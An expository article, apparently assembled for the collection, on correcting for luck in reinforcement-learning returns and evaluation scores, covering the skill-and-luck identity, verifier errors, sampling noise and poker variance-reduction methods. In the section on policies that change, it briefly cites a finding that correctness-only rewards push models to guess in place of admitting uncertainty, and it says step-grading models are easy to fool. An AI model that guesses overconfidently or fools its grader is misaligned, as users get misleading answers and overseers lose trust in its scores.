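# Correcting for luck in the rewards and scores of learned systems

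## Where chance enters a reward or a score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that grades the result, and changes so that actions with high numbers become more likely. People also rank systems by the share of test questions each one answers correctly. Part of every such number is due to chance. Correcting for luck means estimating that part and removing it, so that the rest reflects how good the system's decisions were. Most of the tools for this come from ordinary statistics, but they work only under certain conditions, and training a system tends to break some of those conditions.

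### Policies, returns and values

A thermostat has nearly all the parts of a reinforcement-learning problem, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses one to introduce them. The state is the situation the system is in, here the room's current temperature. The action is turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly, but after much trial and error the policy becomes something like "on below 70, off otherwise". In large systems the policy is a neural network that assigns each action a probability. An episode is one complete run, such as a day of heating, and its return is the total reward.

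Returns differ from one episode to the next, so the theory works with expectations. An expectation is the average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the system follows a given policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it is, in expected return, than the policy's average choice in the same state. Pan and Schölkopf (2024) write this in *Skill or Luck?* as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s and Q(s, a) is the expected return when the system takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Their formulas also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Lambert notes that language-model training usually omits it.

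### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose a system can choose between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble, which gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's mean reward is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, half that of the safe action. A policy that chooses between them by tossing a coin has a value of 0.75, so the advantage is +0.25 for the safe action and −0.25 for the gamble.

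Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise pays nothing. The safe action is better on average, since the gamble's mean payoff is only 0.5. But a learning system that isn't given the odds has to estimate each action's value from the payoffs it receives. If it tries each action once and the gamble wins, the gamble looks five times as good as the safe action. Nine times out of ten the first gamble pays nothing and the system ranks the two actions correctly, but its estimate of the gamble is still wrong, because a single payoff is always 0 or 5 and never the mean.

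Variance measures that scatter as the average squared distance from the mean. For the gamble, it is 0.1 × (5 − 0.5)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.5)² = 2.25. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.5, three times the mean. The safe action has a variance of zero.

### Outcome luck

Outcome luck is the part of a return that chance events in the environment cause. Pan and Schölkopf illustrate it with a lottery in which two people each choose their favourite numbers and one of them wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, but in a fair lottery both choices had the same expected payoff, so the whole difference between the two players is luck. Even if a player picks numbers at random, only the lottery's draw counts as outcome luck, because the pick is part of the player's policy and the draw is outside the player's control. Pan and Schölkopf turn this distinction into an exact formula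 for splitting a return.

For language models, the clearest case is forecasting. A forecasting agent is a language model that searches the web and then states a probability for a future event. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) verified by hand the errors in 150 runs of advanced agents on 30 live questions from the betting site Polymarket. The errors were overstated evidence, illogical steps, and changes of probability that the evidence didn't support. Runs with such errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them, and Chai and colleagues conclude that one cannot detect errors in the process from outcomes. Thirty questions is a small sample for so strong a conclusion, and an error that a reader can spot may still be too small to spoil a forecast. But chance would be a problem whatever their count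 showed, because an event happens only once, and a forecaster who has sound reasons for saying 90% will still be wrong one time in ten.

Rewards of this kind are noisy but can still be useful. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training system that stores each of an agent's predictions, waits for the event to resolve, then computes the reward and updates the model. The paper reports that three open-source models trained this way improved at prediction over time.

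A mathematics problem, by contrast, contains no outcome luck. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the old text with that token added. Nothing outside the model is random, so when a model gets the right answer by chance, that chance came from its own sampling of tokens. Once the model can search the web or deal with people and markets, the environment is random again.

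### Measurement error

A reward can also contain measurement error, which is the difference between the reward a system recorded and the reward its designer intended. If the thermostat's sensor hangs above a radiator and reads three degrees high, the system will collect reward when the room is too cold.

In language-model training, the sensor is a verifier: a program, a test suite or another model that decides whether a response earns reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by how they check. Some extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. Others run the response, such as a computer program that has to pass a set of tests, and a growing number use a language model as the judge. All of them make mistakes. In the survey's simplest example, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5"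 because the answer key has "1/2". *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier's error by comparison with a hypothetical perfect verifier. A perfect verifier is often too expensive or technically impossible to build, so developers train with a cheaper, imperfect one.

Under that definition, nobody can say how large the error in a reward is without first settling what the designer intended the reward to measure. Gupta and Joshi point out that the choice of the true reward is itself a decision. A right answer that rests on faulty steps deserves its reward if the designer only wants right final answers, but if the designer wants valid reasoning, the reward is a false positive, meaning a reward for a wrong response. The forecasting runs above are ambiguous in the same way. A badly argued forecast that comes true is outcome luck to someone who wants accurate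 predictions, and a measurement error to someone who wants good arguments.

### Sampling luck

Scores also contain sampling luck, even when every check is correct. This is the part of a score that comes from which questions, responses or training runs happened to be drawn. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to luck in exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second student may know more, or last year's exam may have been easier.

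In an example from the same study, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. A different set of 100 equally suitable questions would have given different totals, and the standard deviation of such a total is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions. The choice of questions alone could therefore easily produce a gap of 2, even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question. In practice, language models sample their words, so two runs on one question can end in different answers. Wang therefore separates the chance in the questions from the chance in the answers, a distinction that matters when someone tries to reduce the noise by averaging.

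### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n and the standard deviation by the square root of n, so four times as many measurements halve the standard deviation. The table below shows the figures for the gamble. The last column is the probability that the average payoff exceeds 1, making the gamble look better than the safe action.

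| Tries of the gamble | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that the gamble looks better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.50 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.06 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.34 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.08% |

As the number of tries increases, the chance of ranking the actions wrongly rises before it falls. With four tries or fewer, a single win lifts the average above 1, and each extra try makes a win more likely. Averaging works with enough tries, but when an action has a rare, large payoff and all that matters is which action looks better, three or four tries are worse than one.

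Bias, a different kind of error, is the gap between the average that endless repetition would give and the true quantity. Suppose the meter that records the gamble's payoffs adds 0.6 to each one. The recorded average then settles at 1.1. After 10,000 tries its standard deviation is 0.015, so the system will almost certainly rank the gamble above the safe action. The extra data makes this false conclusion look reliable. The expected squared error of an average over n tries is bias² + variance/n, so more tries reduce only the second term.

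The JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, makes the same split in its definitions. Random measurement error is the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement, and it equals the total error minus the systematic error. Its expectation is generally assumed to be zero, so averaging repeated measurements removes it but leaves the systematic error.

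Research on verifiers uses the word "random" in another sense. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when its probability depends on whether the response is right or wrong and on nothing else about the question or the response. Such an error need not average out to zero, so it can bias the score. If a verifier rejects one right answer in five by chance, a model that is always right will average 0.8 however many answers it gives.

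Averaging also reduces only the chance that comes from things that vary between repeats. Running a model fifty times on the same 100 questions removes most of the chance in its answers but none of the chance in the questions, because questions that happen to suit the model suit it in all fifty runs. Wang makes this point about the common practice of reporting the spread between several runs on one test as if it were the whole uncertainty. That spread is the right measure only when those exact questions are what matters, as in a driving test whose questions are public. In forecasting, nobody can rerun an election, so scores have to be averaged across many different events.

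### Why the reward is so often a 0 or a 1

The current method for training language models on outcomes is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In Lambert's account, developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable model by first teaching it to follow instructions, then tuning it to human preferences, and then applying RLVR to tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and code. Its share of training has grown quickly. The open recipe Tülu 3 used RLVR on about 10,000 prompts as a final polish, while several of the 2026 recipes Lambert describes run extensive reinforcement learning on a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one model.

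In one round of training, the model writes several responses to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a reward. The training algorithm compares the rewards within the group, then raises the probability of the responses that did better and lowers that of the others. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, described the procedure in an October 2025 interview with Patel. If, say, three of a hundred attempts at a problem reach the answer at the back of the book, training makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", since a minute of work yields a single number. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the formal version, in which all tokens of a response receive the same reward, for instance +1 if the response is correct and −1 if it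 isn't.

The reward has only two levels because checking a final answer takes one comparison. Karpathy told Patel that grading each step would give more information, but that nobody has a reliable automatic way to assign partial credit, and that the language models developers use to grade steps are easy to fool. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* notes that if a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected return is the probability of success. Training on this reward therefore maximises accuracy, at least as the verifier measures it.

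A 0-or-1 reward is also noisy. If the model succeeds with probability p, the reward's variance is p(1 − p). For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, the variance is 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3, three times the mean of 0.1. The gamble has the same ratio of standard deviation to mean because it is a 0-or-1 reward with p = 0.1, multiplied by five.

### Fixed odds and moving odds

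The discussion of averaging so far has assumed that the probabilities stay fixed during measurement. This holds for a finished system, whose policy no longer changes. Its hundredth try at a given task has the same probabilities as its first, so more data brings the average closer to whatever value the measurement is centred on. The assumption may not hold for a system in training, because each update changes the policy that produces the next batch of data.

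Training first changes the situations the thermostat encounters. Before training, it encounters freezing and stifling rooms, but afterward it keeps the room near 70 degrees and collects almost no data at other temperatures. Whatever it recorded about cold rooms therefore dates from an earlier policy.

How risky the policy's actions are can change too. If a few early wins push the coin-toss policy to gamble nine times in ten, its value drops from 0.75 to 0.55 and the standard deviation of its payoff rises from about 1.1 to 1.4. The gamble is as bad as before, but its advantage moves from −0.25 to −0.05 because advantage compares an action with the policy's own average, which has fallen. Only one try in ten now tests the safe action. In language models, the reward itself can encourage gambling. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that a reward for correctness alone gives a model an incentive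 to guess when it is uncertain, because a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn 0.

A verifier's mistakes can also bring chance into a reward. According to Egashira and colleagues, what they call random errors keep the same rates throughout training, while the rates of errors that depend on some feature of the response can drift, because the policy may learn to produce or avoid that feature. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates for verifiers were measured on a fixed set of outputs. If a developer measures a verifier only once, before training starts, the error rate applies to the responses of the initial model, which changes with the first update.

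## Dividing a result into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf derived a formula that splits the return of any single episode into the value at the start, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of chance events (luck). Averaging over many episodes shows how good a policy is, but not how much of one particular return was luck.

### Deriving the identity

An episode's final return can be forecast at any point by adding the rewards so far to the expected rewards still to come if the system keeps to its policy. At the start, the forecast is V(s₀), the value of the first state. Each step then updates it twice. When the system chooses action a in state s, the expected return from s onward changes from V(s) to Q(s, a). When the environment responds with a reward r and a new state s′, it changes again, from Q(s, a) to r + V(s′). At the end of the episode, no rewards remain to be predicted,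 so the forecast equals the return.

The change that comes from the action is the advantage. Pan and Schölkopf treat the change that comes from the environment as an advantage too. They imagine a second player, nature, who moves after each of the agent's actions and picks what happens next, always with the environment's own fixed probabilities. Nature's advantage is how much better its move was for the agent than its average move. For step t, leaving out the discount factor, the two changes are:

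Skill: Aₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)

Luck: Bₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Adding them cancels Q and leaves rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Summed over the whole episode, the value of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so those values cancel as well. The value of a finished episode is zero, which leaves only the rewards and V(s₀):

Return = V(s₀) + sum of all Aₜ + sum of all Bₜ

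This holds exactly for every episode, whichever policy produced it. The luck term above comes from Pan and Schölkopf (2026), *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their 2024 paper, they assumed that the state and action determine the reward, so luck could enter only through the next state. The 2026 version also covers random rewards, such as the gamble's payoff.

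In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the reward and the next state. Q(s, a) then equals r + V(s′), so the luck term is zero at every step, and any gap between the return and V(s₀) comes from the agent's actions. Calling this gap "skill" is slightly misleading. If a language model picks at random among four answers, its value is 0.25 and a correct guess has an advantage of +0.75. People would call that a lucky guess, but it falls under the skill term because the randomness came from the policy.

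### The gamble, divided

For the earlier policy that tosses a coin between a safe 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 5, the identity gives:

| Episode | Value at the start | Skill | Luck | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe action | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble, won | 0.75 | −0.25 | +4.5 | 5 |
| Gamble, lost | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |

The decision to gamble scores −0.25 whether it wins or loses. The luck terms average to 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.

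Now let the policy gamble with probability q. Its value is (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − 0.5q. The average squared return is (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.1 × 25 = 1 + 1.5q, and subtracting the square of the value gives the variance:

1 + 1.5q − (1 − 0.5q)² = 2.5q − 0.25q²

Luck averages zero after either action, so it is uncorrelated with skill and their variances add. Skill contributes 0.25q(1 − q) and luck contributes 2.25q.

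| Probability of gambling | Value | Advantage of gambling | Variance from skill | Variance from luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.45 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

The environment is the same in every row, but the amount of luck in the results depends on the policy. How much luck a game involves can therefore be stated only for a given policy.

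### Learning the terms from another policy's data

In practice the system has to estimate V, A and B from recorded episodes, many of which come from earlier versions of the policy. Such data is called off-policy because the policy that gathered it, the behaviour policy, differs from the one whose values are wanted, the target policy. The usual remedy is importance sampling, which weights each record by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. These weights can get so large that the variance of the estimates is unbounded.

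Pan and Schölkopf's method, Off-policy Direct Advantage Estimation (Off-policy DAE), needs no such weights. It fits three functions so that their sum matches the return of each recorded episode, minimising the squared error. Two centring constraints prevent the method from getting a perfect fit by labelling all variation as luck. The estimated advantages must average zero under the target policy's action probabilities, and the estimated luck must average zero under the environment's transition probabilities.

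The gamble shows why this is enough. The unknowns are the value V, the advantages of the safe action and the gamble, and the luck of a win and of a loss. The three kinds of episode give three equations:

- V + A(safe) = 1
- V + A(gamble) + B(win) = 5
- V + A(gamble) + B(loss) = 0

The centring constraints supply two more equations: 0.5 × A(safe) + 0.5 × A(gamble) = 0, and 0.1 × B(win) + 0.9 × B(loss) = 0. These five equations in five unknowns have one solution, the numbers in the first table. None of them depends on how often the behaviour policy gambled. To evaluate a policy that gambles nine times in ten, we change the weights in the advantage constraint to 0.1 and 0.9, and the same records give a value of 0.55. Pan and Schölkopf prove in general that the true functions minimise the mismatch, and that they are the only ones that do if the behaviour policy has some chance of reaching every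 possible transition.

Leaving out the luck term biases the estimate, as a small counterexample in the paper shows. Half the time, an episode ends immediately with no reward. Otherwise, the agent chooses between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. A target policy that takes the rewarded action 90% of the time has a value of 0.45. If the data comes from a policy that chooses each action equally often, the paper's formula for the fit without luck gives about 0.34, and more data won't remove the error.

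The constraint on luck is hard to enforce because it requires an average over every possible next state, and the system doesn't know their probabilities. Pan and Schölkopf therefore train a second network, a conditional variational autoencoder, to sort transitions into 16 categories, which can be thought of as the environment's possible responses. The network learns to predict how likely each category is before the next state appears and to identify which category fits afterward. The luck estimate is the score of the category that occurred minus the score expected beforehand, so it averages roughly zero.

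### Results on small and full-sized Atari games

Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. They compared agents with no correction, with the skill term only (plain DAE), with both terms, and with Tree Backup, an older off-policy method. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, and the scores below are means over 20 random seeds. In these runs, each update used 32 steps of recorded rewards and an estimated value for the rewards after that.

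| Game | No correction | Skill term only | Skill and luck terms | Tree Backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix (random) | 2.0 | 215 | 269 | 39 |
| Freeway (random) | 8.2 | 58.8 | 62.9 | 5.1 |
| Seaquest (random) | 4.0 | 822 | 1,225 | 266 |
| Breakout (deterministic) | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 | 10,140 |
| Space Invaders (deterministic) | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 | 17,374 |

The luck term helped in all three random games, by 49% in Seaquest but only 7% in Freeway. With 8 steps instead of 32, the gain in Asterix was within the noise (156 against 162, each with a standard error of nearly 6). In Breakout, where the luck term should be zero in theory, the two DAE versions differ by about 750 points. This is also within the noise, because each score has a standard error of about 600, so their difference has one of about 850. The luck term did help in Space Invaders, although that game is deterministic.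 Pan and Schölkopf think this is probably because the agent can't see the game's full state, so some transitions look random to it.

The comparison holds the number of frames equal but not the amount of computation. Training took about 2 hours per agent without the transition model and about 15 with it. The 2026 paper replaces that model with one that needs much less computation because it predicts a compressed summary of the next screen instead of the screen itself. On 47 full-sized Atari games, the complete method scored 2.79 on a normalised scale, and the version without the luck term scored 1.75. Both papers measure how well the agents play. The improvement in play is decent evidence that the luck term captures something real, but neither experiment checks whether the luck assigned to an individual episode is correct.

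### Risks taken knowingly

When someone gambles knowing the odds, the identity counts the expected effect of that choice, −0.25, as skill and the rest of the result as luck. One might object that the whole result is their own doing, because they chose to expose themselves to chance, but the division seems right as long as the expected return is what the agent should care about. Suppose instead that the agent needs 5 to pay off a debt and anything less is worthless. The reward should then be 1 for reaching 5 and 0 otherwise. Under that reward, the coin-toss policy has a value of 0.05, gambling has an advantage of +0.05, and a win adds 0.9 of luck. The same bet is now the skilful choice, so the identity misjudges it only when applied to the wrong reward.

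Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, object to advantages for a different reason. An advantage averages over all possible futures, so it doesn't measure what an action did in the episode that took place. Their method replays the episode with some of the actions replaced by fresh draws from a baseline policy. Wherever the replay matches the original, it reuses the original chance events. Each action's credit is its contribution to the difference in return, averaged over all combinations of replaced actions. This average is a Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's fair share of a joint payoff.

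When the coin-toss policy gambles and wins, half the replays gamble again and reuse the payoff of 5, and half take the safe action and get 1. The replays average 3, so the credit for gambling is 5 − 3 = +2. After a loss, the replays average 0.5, so the credit is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Weighted by the odds, these credits average −0.25, which is exactly the advantage. Li and colleagues prove that training on their credits leads to the same optimal policy as training on the original rewards, and in a noisy 100-step test their method learned more reliably than ten others. However, it needs a simulator that can be reset to earlier states. Luck also still affects the credit for a single decision, since a bad bet earns positive credit if it wins.

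### Information that only the player has

The split also depends on what the person computing it knows. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the gamble is about to win, and a player who has noticed this gambles only when it is lit. That player earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 per episode on average. An observer who doesn't know about the lamp, and judges the player against the coin-toss policy, will still record each win as −0.25 skill and +4.5 luck.

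Adding the lamp to the state changes how the same win divides into skill and luck. With the lamp lit, the coin-toss policy earns 3 on average (5 half the time and 1 half the time). The lighting of the lamp is therefore luck of 3 − 0.75 = +2.25, and the decision to gamble is skill of 5 − 3 = +2. The win was mostly ordinary good luck that the player used well, though without the lamp in the state it looked like a reckless bet that happened to pay off. An observer who doesn't know about the lamp does have one clue that something is missing, because luck should average zero and this player's luck averages +0.45 per episode, however long the observer watches.

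Pan and Schölkopf's 2026 paper handles hidden information by replacing the state with the agent's whole observed history. This history can't recover what the agent never saw, which still ends up in the luck term, but remembering it can matter a lot. In BattleZone, a tank game with a restricted view, a network with memory learned to predict the next observation with much less uncertainty than one that saw only the last four frames. Some of the game's apparent randomness was therefore due to forgotten information. In Pong, where almost everything is on the screen, the two networks predicted equally well. Across the 47 games, removing the memory cut the score from 2.79 to 2.33.

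Dropping a variable can also make a position look safer than it is. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor where an agent must fetch a key and then open a door. In training the agent always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can ignore the key and predict its reward from its location alone. If it is then placed near the door without the key, it walks straight to the door and gets a reward of zero. A split based on location would record this as very bad luck, even though nothing random happened. The value estimate was wrong because the policy had never produced this situation before.

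### When the policy changes

Suau also derives a formula that explains why the advantage of gambling shrank from −0.50 to 0 in the table above. If the state contains everything relevant, the advantage of an action is (1 − the probability that the policy takes it) × (its Q minus the average Q of the other actions). For the gamble this is (1 − q) × (0.5 − 1), which is 0 when the policy always gambles (q = 1). No episode then shows a lack of skill, and the harm from gambling appears only in the first term of the identity, the value at the start, which has fallen to 0.5.

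In longer tasks Q itself changes too, because the value of an early action depends on what the policy does later. Li and colleagues built a test in which the first action selects one of two branches. On one, a coin toss decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the other, the skill branch, the reward is 1 if the agent gets its last action right. For a policy that acts at random, both branches are worth 0.5 (ignoring discounting), so the first action has an advantage of zero either way. Once the policy has learned the last action but still picks branches at random, the skill branch is worth 1 and choosing it has an advantage of +0.25, even though the first action and the environment are unchanged.

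Skill scores therefore can't rank systems if each is computed against the system's own policy, but they can if all are computed against one fixed reference policy. A policy's expected return is the reference policy's value plus the expected sum of the reference advantages along that policy's path, because the luck terms average zero. Against the coin-toss policy, which has a value of 0.75, always gambling scores −0.25 and always playing safe scores +0.25, so their true values are 0.5 and 1.

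The choice of baseline still affects how much credit each step gets. Li and colleagues computed their credits for a 13-step solution to a small puzzle in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Nearly every step received a similar share when the baseline was random, because every step had to be right. When the baseline could already walk to the goal, the steps after the door received almost no credit.

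### When the value estimate is wrong

The identity holds even when its inputs are wrong. Suppose someone believes that the gamble wins three times in ten. They would estimate its mean payoff at 1.5 and the value of the coin-toss policy at 1.25, so gambling would appear to have an advantage of +0.25. A win would then count as +3.5 of luck and a loss as −1.5. The terms still add up to 5 and 0 because any error in V or Q cancels in the sum, so correct totals are no evidence that the split is correct. Average luck is a better check. In this example it is 0.1 × 3.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −1 per gamble, and if the average stays that far from zero over many gambles, the player has probably misjudged the odds.

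A system can rely less on its value estimates by using more of the rewards it observed, but this adds noise. Li and colleagues show that the bias in their credits is at most 2γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) times the largest error in the value function, where λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1 and γ is a discount factor. The bias can reach almost twice the largest error at λ = 0 and falls to zero at λ = 1, where the method uses only observed and simulated rewards.

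### Shares of variance in whole games

Statisticians and lawyers tend to ask about a game as a whole, for instance whether poker is mainly a game of chance. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) splits the variance of a game's outcome into a chance component and a remainder. An extensive-form game is written out as a tree of all possible moves, with chance as one of the players. If many groups played the same poker hand with the deck in the same order, we could average their results. The chance component is how much this average varies from one deck order to another.

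Researchers estimated how much of the variance in players' profit came from the cards, using about 150,000 hands of two-player poker against DeepStack, a poker program. They trained a neural network to predict a player's profit from the cards alone. For most players, the cards explained between 0% and 2% of the variance. A network that had failed to learn how the cards affect profit would also produce a low figure, so the estimate is reliable only if the network learned this well.

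Even if the number is accurate, it doesn't mean that poker is 98% skill, and Cloud and Laber argue against reading it as a measure of luck. Their counterexample is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who moves at random. If the player also moves at random, their average result is zero whatever the opponent plays, so the chance component is zero, even though the outcome seems to the player to be all chance. The chance component leaves out any effect of chance that depends on what the player does.

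In Cloud and Laber's formula, each point where chance moves contributes the variance of nature's advantages there, times the probability that play reaches the point, times the probability that the players' own moves lead to it. The variance of Pan and Schölkopf's luck terms omits the last factor. In the gamble with the coin-toss policy, their luck terms account for 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.125 of the total variance of about 1.19, or 95%. Cloud and Laber's chance component is half as large, at 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625, or 47%. The other half is interaction between chance and the player's choice, because a winning draw adds nothing to the score of a player who took the safe action.

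A single learning agent has no more control over an opponent's blunder than over the cards, so the identity would count the blunder as luck. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024) instead treats uncertainty about an opponent's strategy as part of skill. Cloud and Laber separate the effects of opponents from those of chance. They think their measure could be used in court to show that chance clearly dominates a game, if the chance component exceeds half the variance, but that a small component would not settle whether it does.

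## Luck-adjusted scores in games

An evaluator can fairly correct a poker score for luck by subtracting any estimate of the luck that averages zero, because this doesn't change the player's expected result. If the estimate is reasonably accurate, the score also becomes less noisy. Dividing a hand exactly into skill and luck would require the true value of every position, and no-limit poker has far too many positions for that.

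### Subtracting a quantity with a known average

Statisticians call this the method of control variates. Let v be the result of one hand, and let w be some other number from the same hand whose average, ω, the evaluator knows. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, write the adjusted result as

v − c(w − ω)

where c is any constant. The bracket averages zero, so the adjusted result has the same mean as v. Its variance is

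Var(v) + c² Var(w) − 2c Cov(v, w)

The covariance, Cov(v, w), is positive when v and w tend to be high together. The best coefficient is c = Cov(v, w) / Var(w), which reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) Var(v), where ρ is the correlation between v and w. This removes 81% of the variance when the correlation is 0.9, but only 25% when it is 0.5.

In blackjack, a natural choice for w is the amount that a standard strategy would have won on the same cards. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, by White and Bowling, describes how Wolfe did this with a strategy whose average winnings were known, and cut the standard deviation of the score fifty-fold. However, the method only works in games with one player, and White and Bowling note that it penalizes nearly optimal decisions too heavily when they turn out badly.

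### Dealing the same cards twice

Duplicate bridge corrects for the luck of the deal without a formula. Several pairs play the same deals from the same seats, and the organisers compare each pair only with the others who held those cards. Poker researchers similarly deal every hand twice, with the seats swapped the second time. A program's memory can be cleared between the two playings, but people would remember the cards, so organisers recruit human players in pairs and put them in separate rooms, where each holds the cards dealt to the other's opponent.

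Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls the resulting improvement modest. Two copies of a hand yield only one measurement, and players still add chance by choosing between actions at random, as good poker requires. Organisers used the pairing in a match between the program Claudico and four professionals. Claudico lost by over 90 milli-big-blinds (mbb) a hand, which professionals consider a huge margin. An mbb is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Even after 80,000 hands over seven days, the loss was only on the edge of statistical significance.

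### Correcting every chance event

*Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) shows how to correct for chance throughout a game without replaying anything. The evaluator picks a value function, which is a guess at the player's final winnings from each position. The evaluator uses these guesses in place of the true values to estimate the luck of every card, then subtracts the total luck from the final result. The remaining score is called the advantage sum.

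The guesses don't have to be right. If the evaluator wrongly values a win at 4 and a loss at 0 in the gamble that pays 5 one time in ten, its average guess before the draw is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. A win then counts as 3.6 of luck and a loss as −0.4.

| Outcome | Probability | Payoff | Estimated luck | Adjusted result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win | 0.1 | 5 | +3.6 | 1.4 |
| Loss | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

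The mean of the adjusted results is 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is the gamble's true mean, and the correction reduces the variance from 2.25 to 0.09. If the evaluator assigns a value of g to a win, the variance is 0.09 × (5 − g)², which is zero at g = 5 and 2.25 again at g = 10. When g is above 10, the adjusted score is noisier than the raw payoff, but its mean is still 0.5.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that an advantage sum is unbiased for any value function and any behaviour by the players, because the correction for the next card averages zero under the true odds of the cards, whatever happened earlier in the hand. They also prove that every unbiased score is an advantage sum for some value function, and that the true values give the lowest variance. Because the score is unbiased, players can't raise their expected score by adapting their play to the scoring method.

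Zinkevich and colleagues illustrate a misleading result with a poker hand in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. The first three shared cards include two sixes, and Bob wins nine small bets. But Alice had a large advantage before those cards were dealt, and in the last round she saved one big bet by checking and calling where most players would have bet. They judge that she outplayed Bob and lost because of an unlucky deal.

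An early value function for poker came from a betting policy that an expert wrote by hand. In 70,000 hands of a program playing itself, it cut the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets a hand, so the same precision takes less than a fifth of the hands. White and Bowling's method, MIVAT, instead uses machine learning to fit the value function to records of past play. They trained it on 450,000 hands and tested it on 50,000 others. In limit poker, where the rules fix the bet sizes, MIVAT cut the standard deviation from 5.67 to 2.39, nearly as low as the 2.24 that the expert's version achieved. In no-limit poker, the reduction was only about 23%.

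### Using what is known about a player

MIVAT requires the odds of the cards but no knowledge of how anyone plays, so it can't remove the chance in the players' own choices. When the policy tosses a coin to choose between the safe action and the gamble, a perfect correction for the draw gives a score of 1 after the safe action and 0.5 after the gamble. The remaining variance, 0.0625, comes entirely from the coin. An evaluator who knows that the coin is fair can correct for the toss in the same way, and every episode then scores 0.75.

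Poker programs can supply this sort of information, since they can report how often they would take each action with each hand. An older technique, imaginary observations, uses these frequencies to average over the cards that the program might have held. Suppose a program is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and it always bets the strong one but bets the weak one only half the time. It bets and the opponent calls, so it would win 10 with the strong hand or lose 10 with the weak one. Given the bet, the odds are two to one that the hand is strong, so the score is ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 10 = +3.3, whichever hand the program had. The evaluator doesn't need the opponent's strategy, because the opponent couldn't see the cards and would have called either way.

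Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) combine the two ideas in *AIVAT*. AIVAT (the action-informed value assessment tool) corrects for the cards and for the choices of any player with a known strategy, and averages over the private cards that player could have held. The researchers compared the methods on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em that a program played against itself. The last column below is calculated from the standard deviations.

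| Method | What the evaluator must know | Standard deviation (chips a hand) | Hands needed, relative to AIVAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw winnings | Nothing | 25.96 | 10.3 |
| MIVAT | Odds of the cards | 21.29 | 6.9 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | Odds of the cards, one player's strategy | 16.07 | 3.9 |
| AIVAT | Odds of the cards, one player's strategy | 8.10 | 1 |

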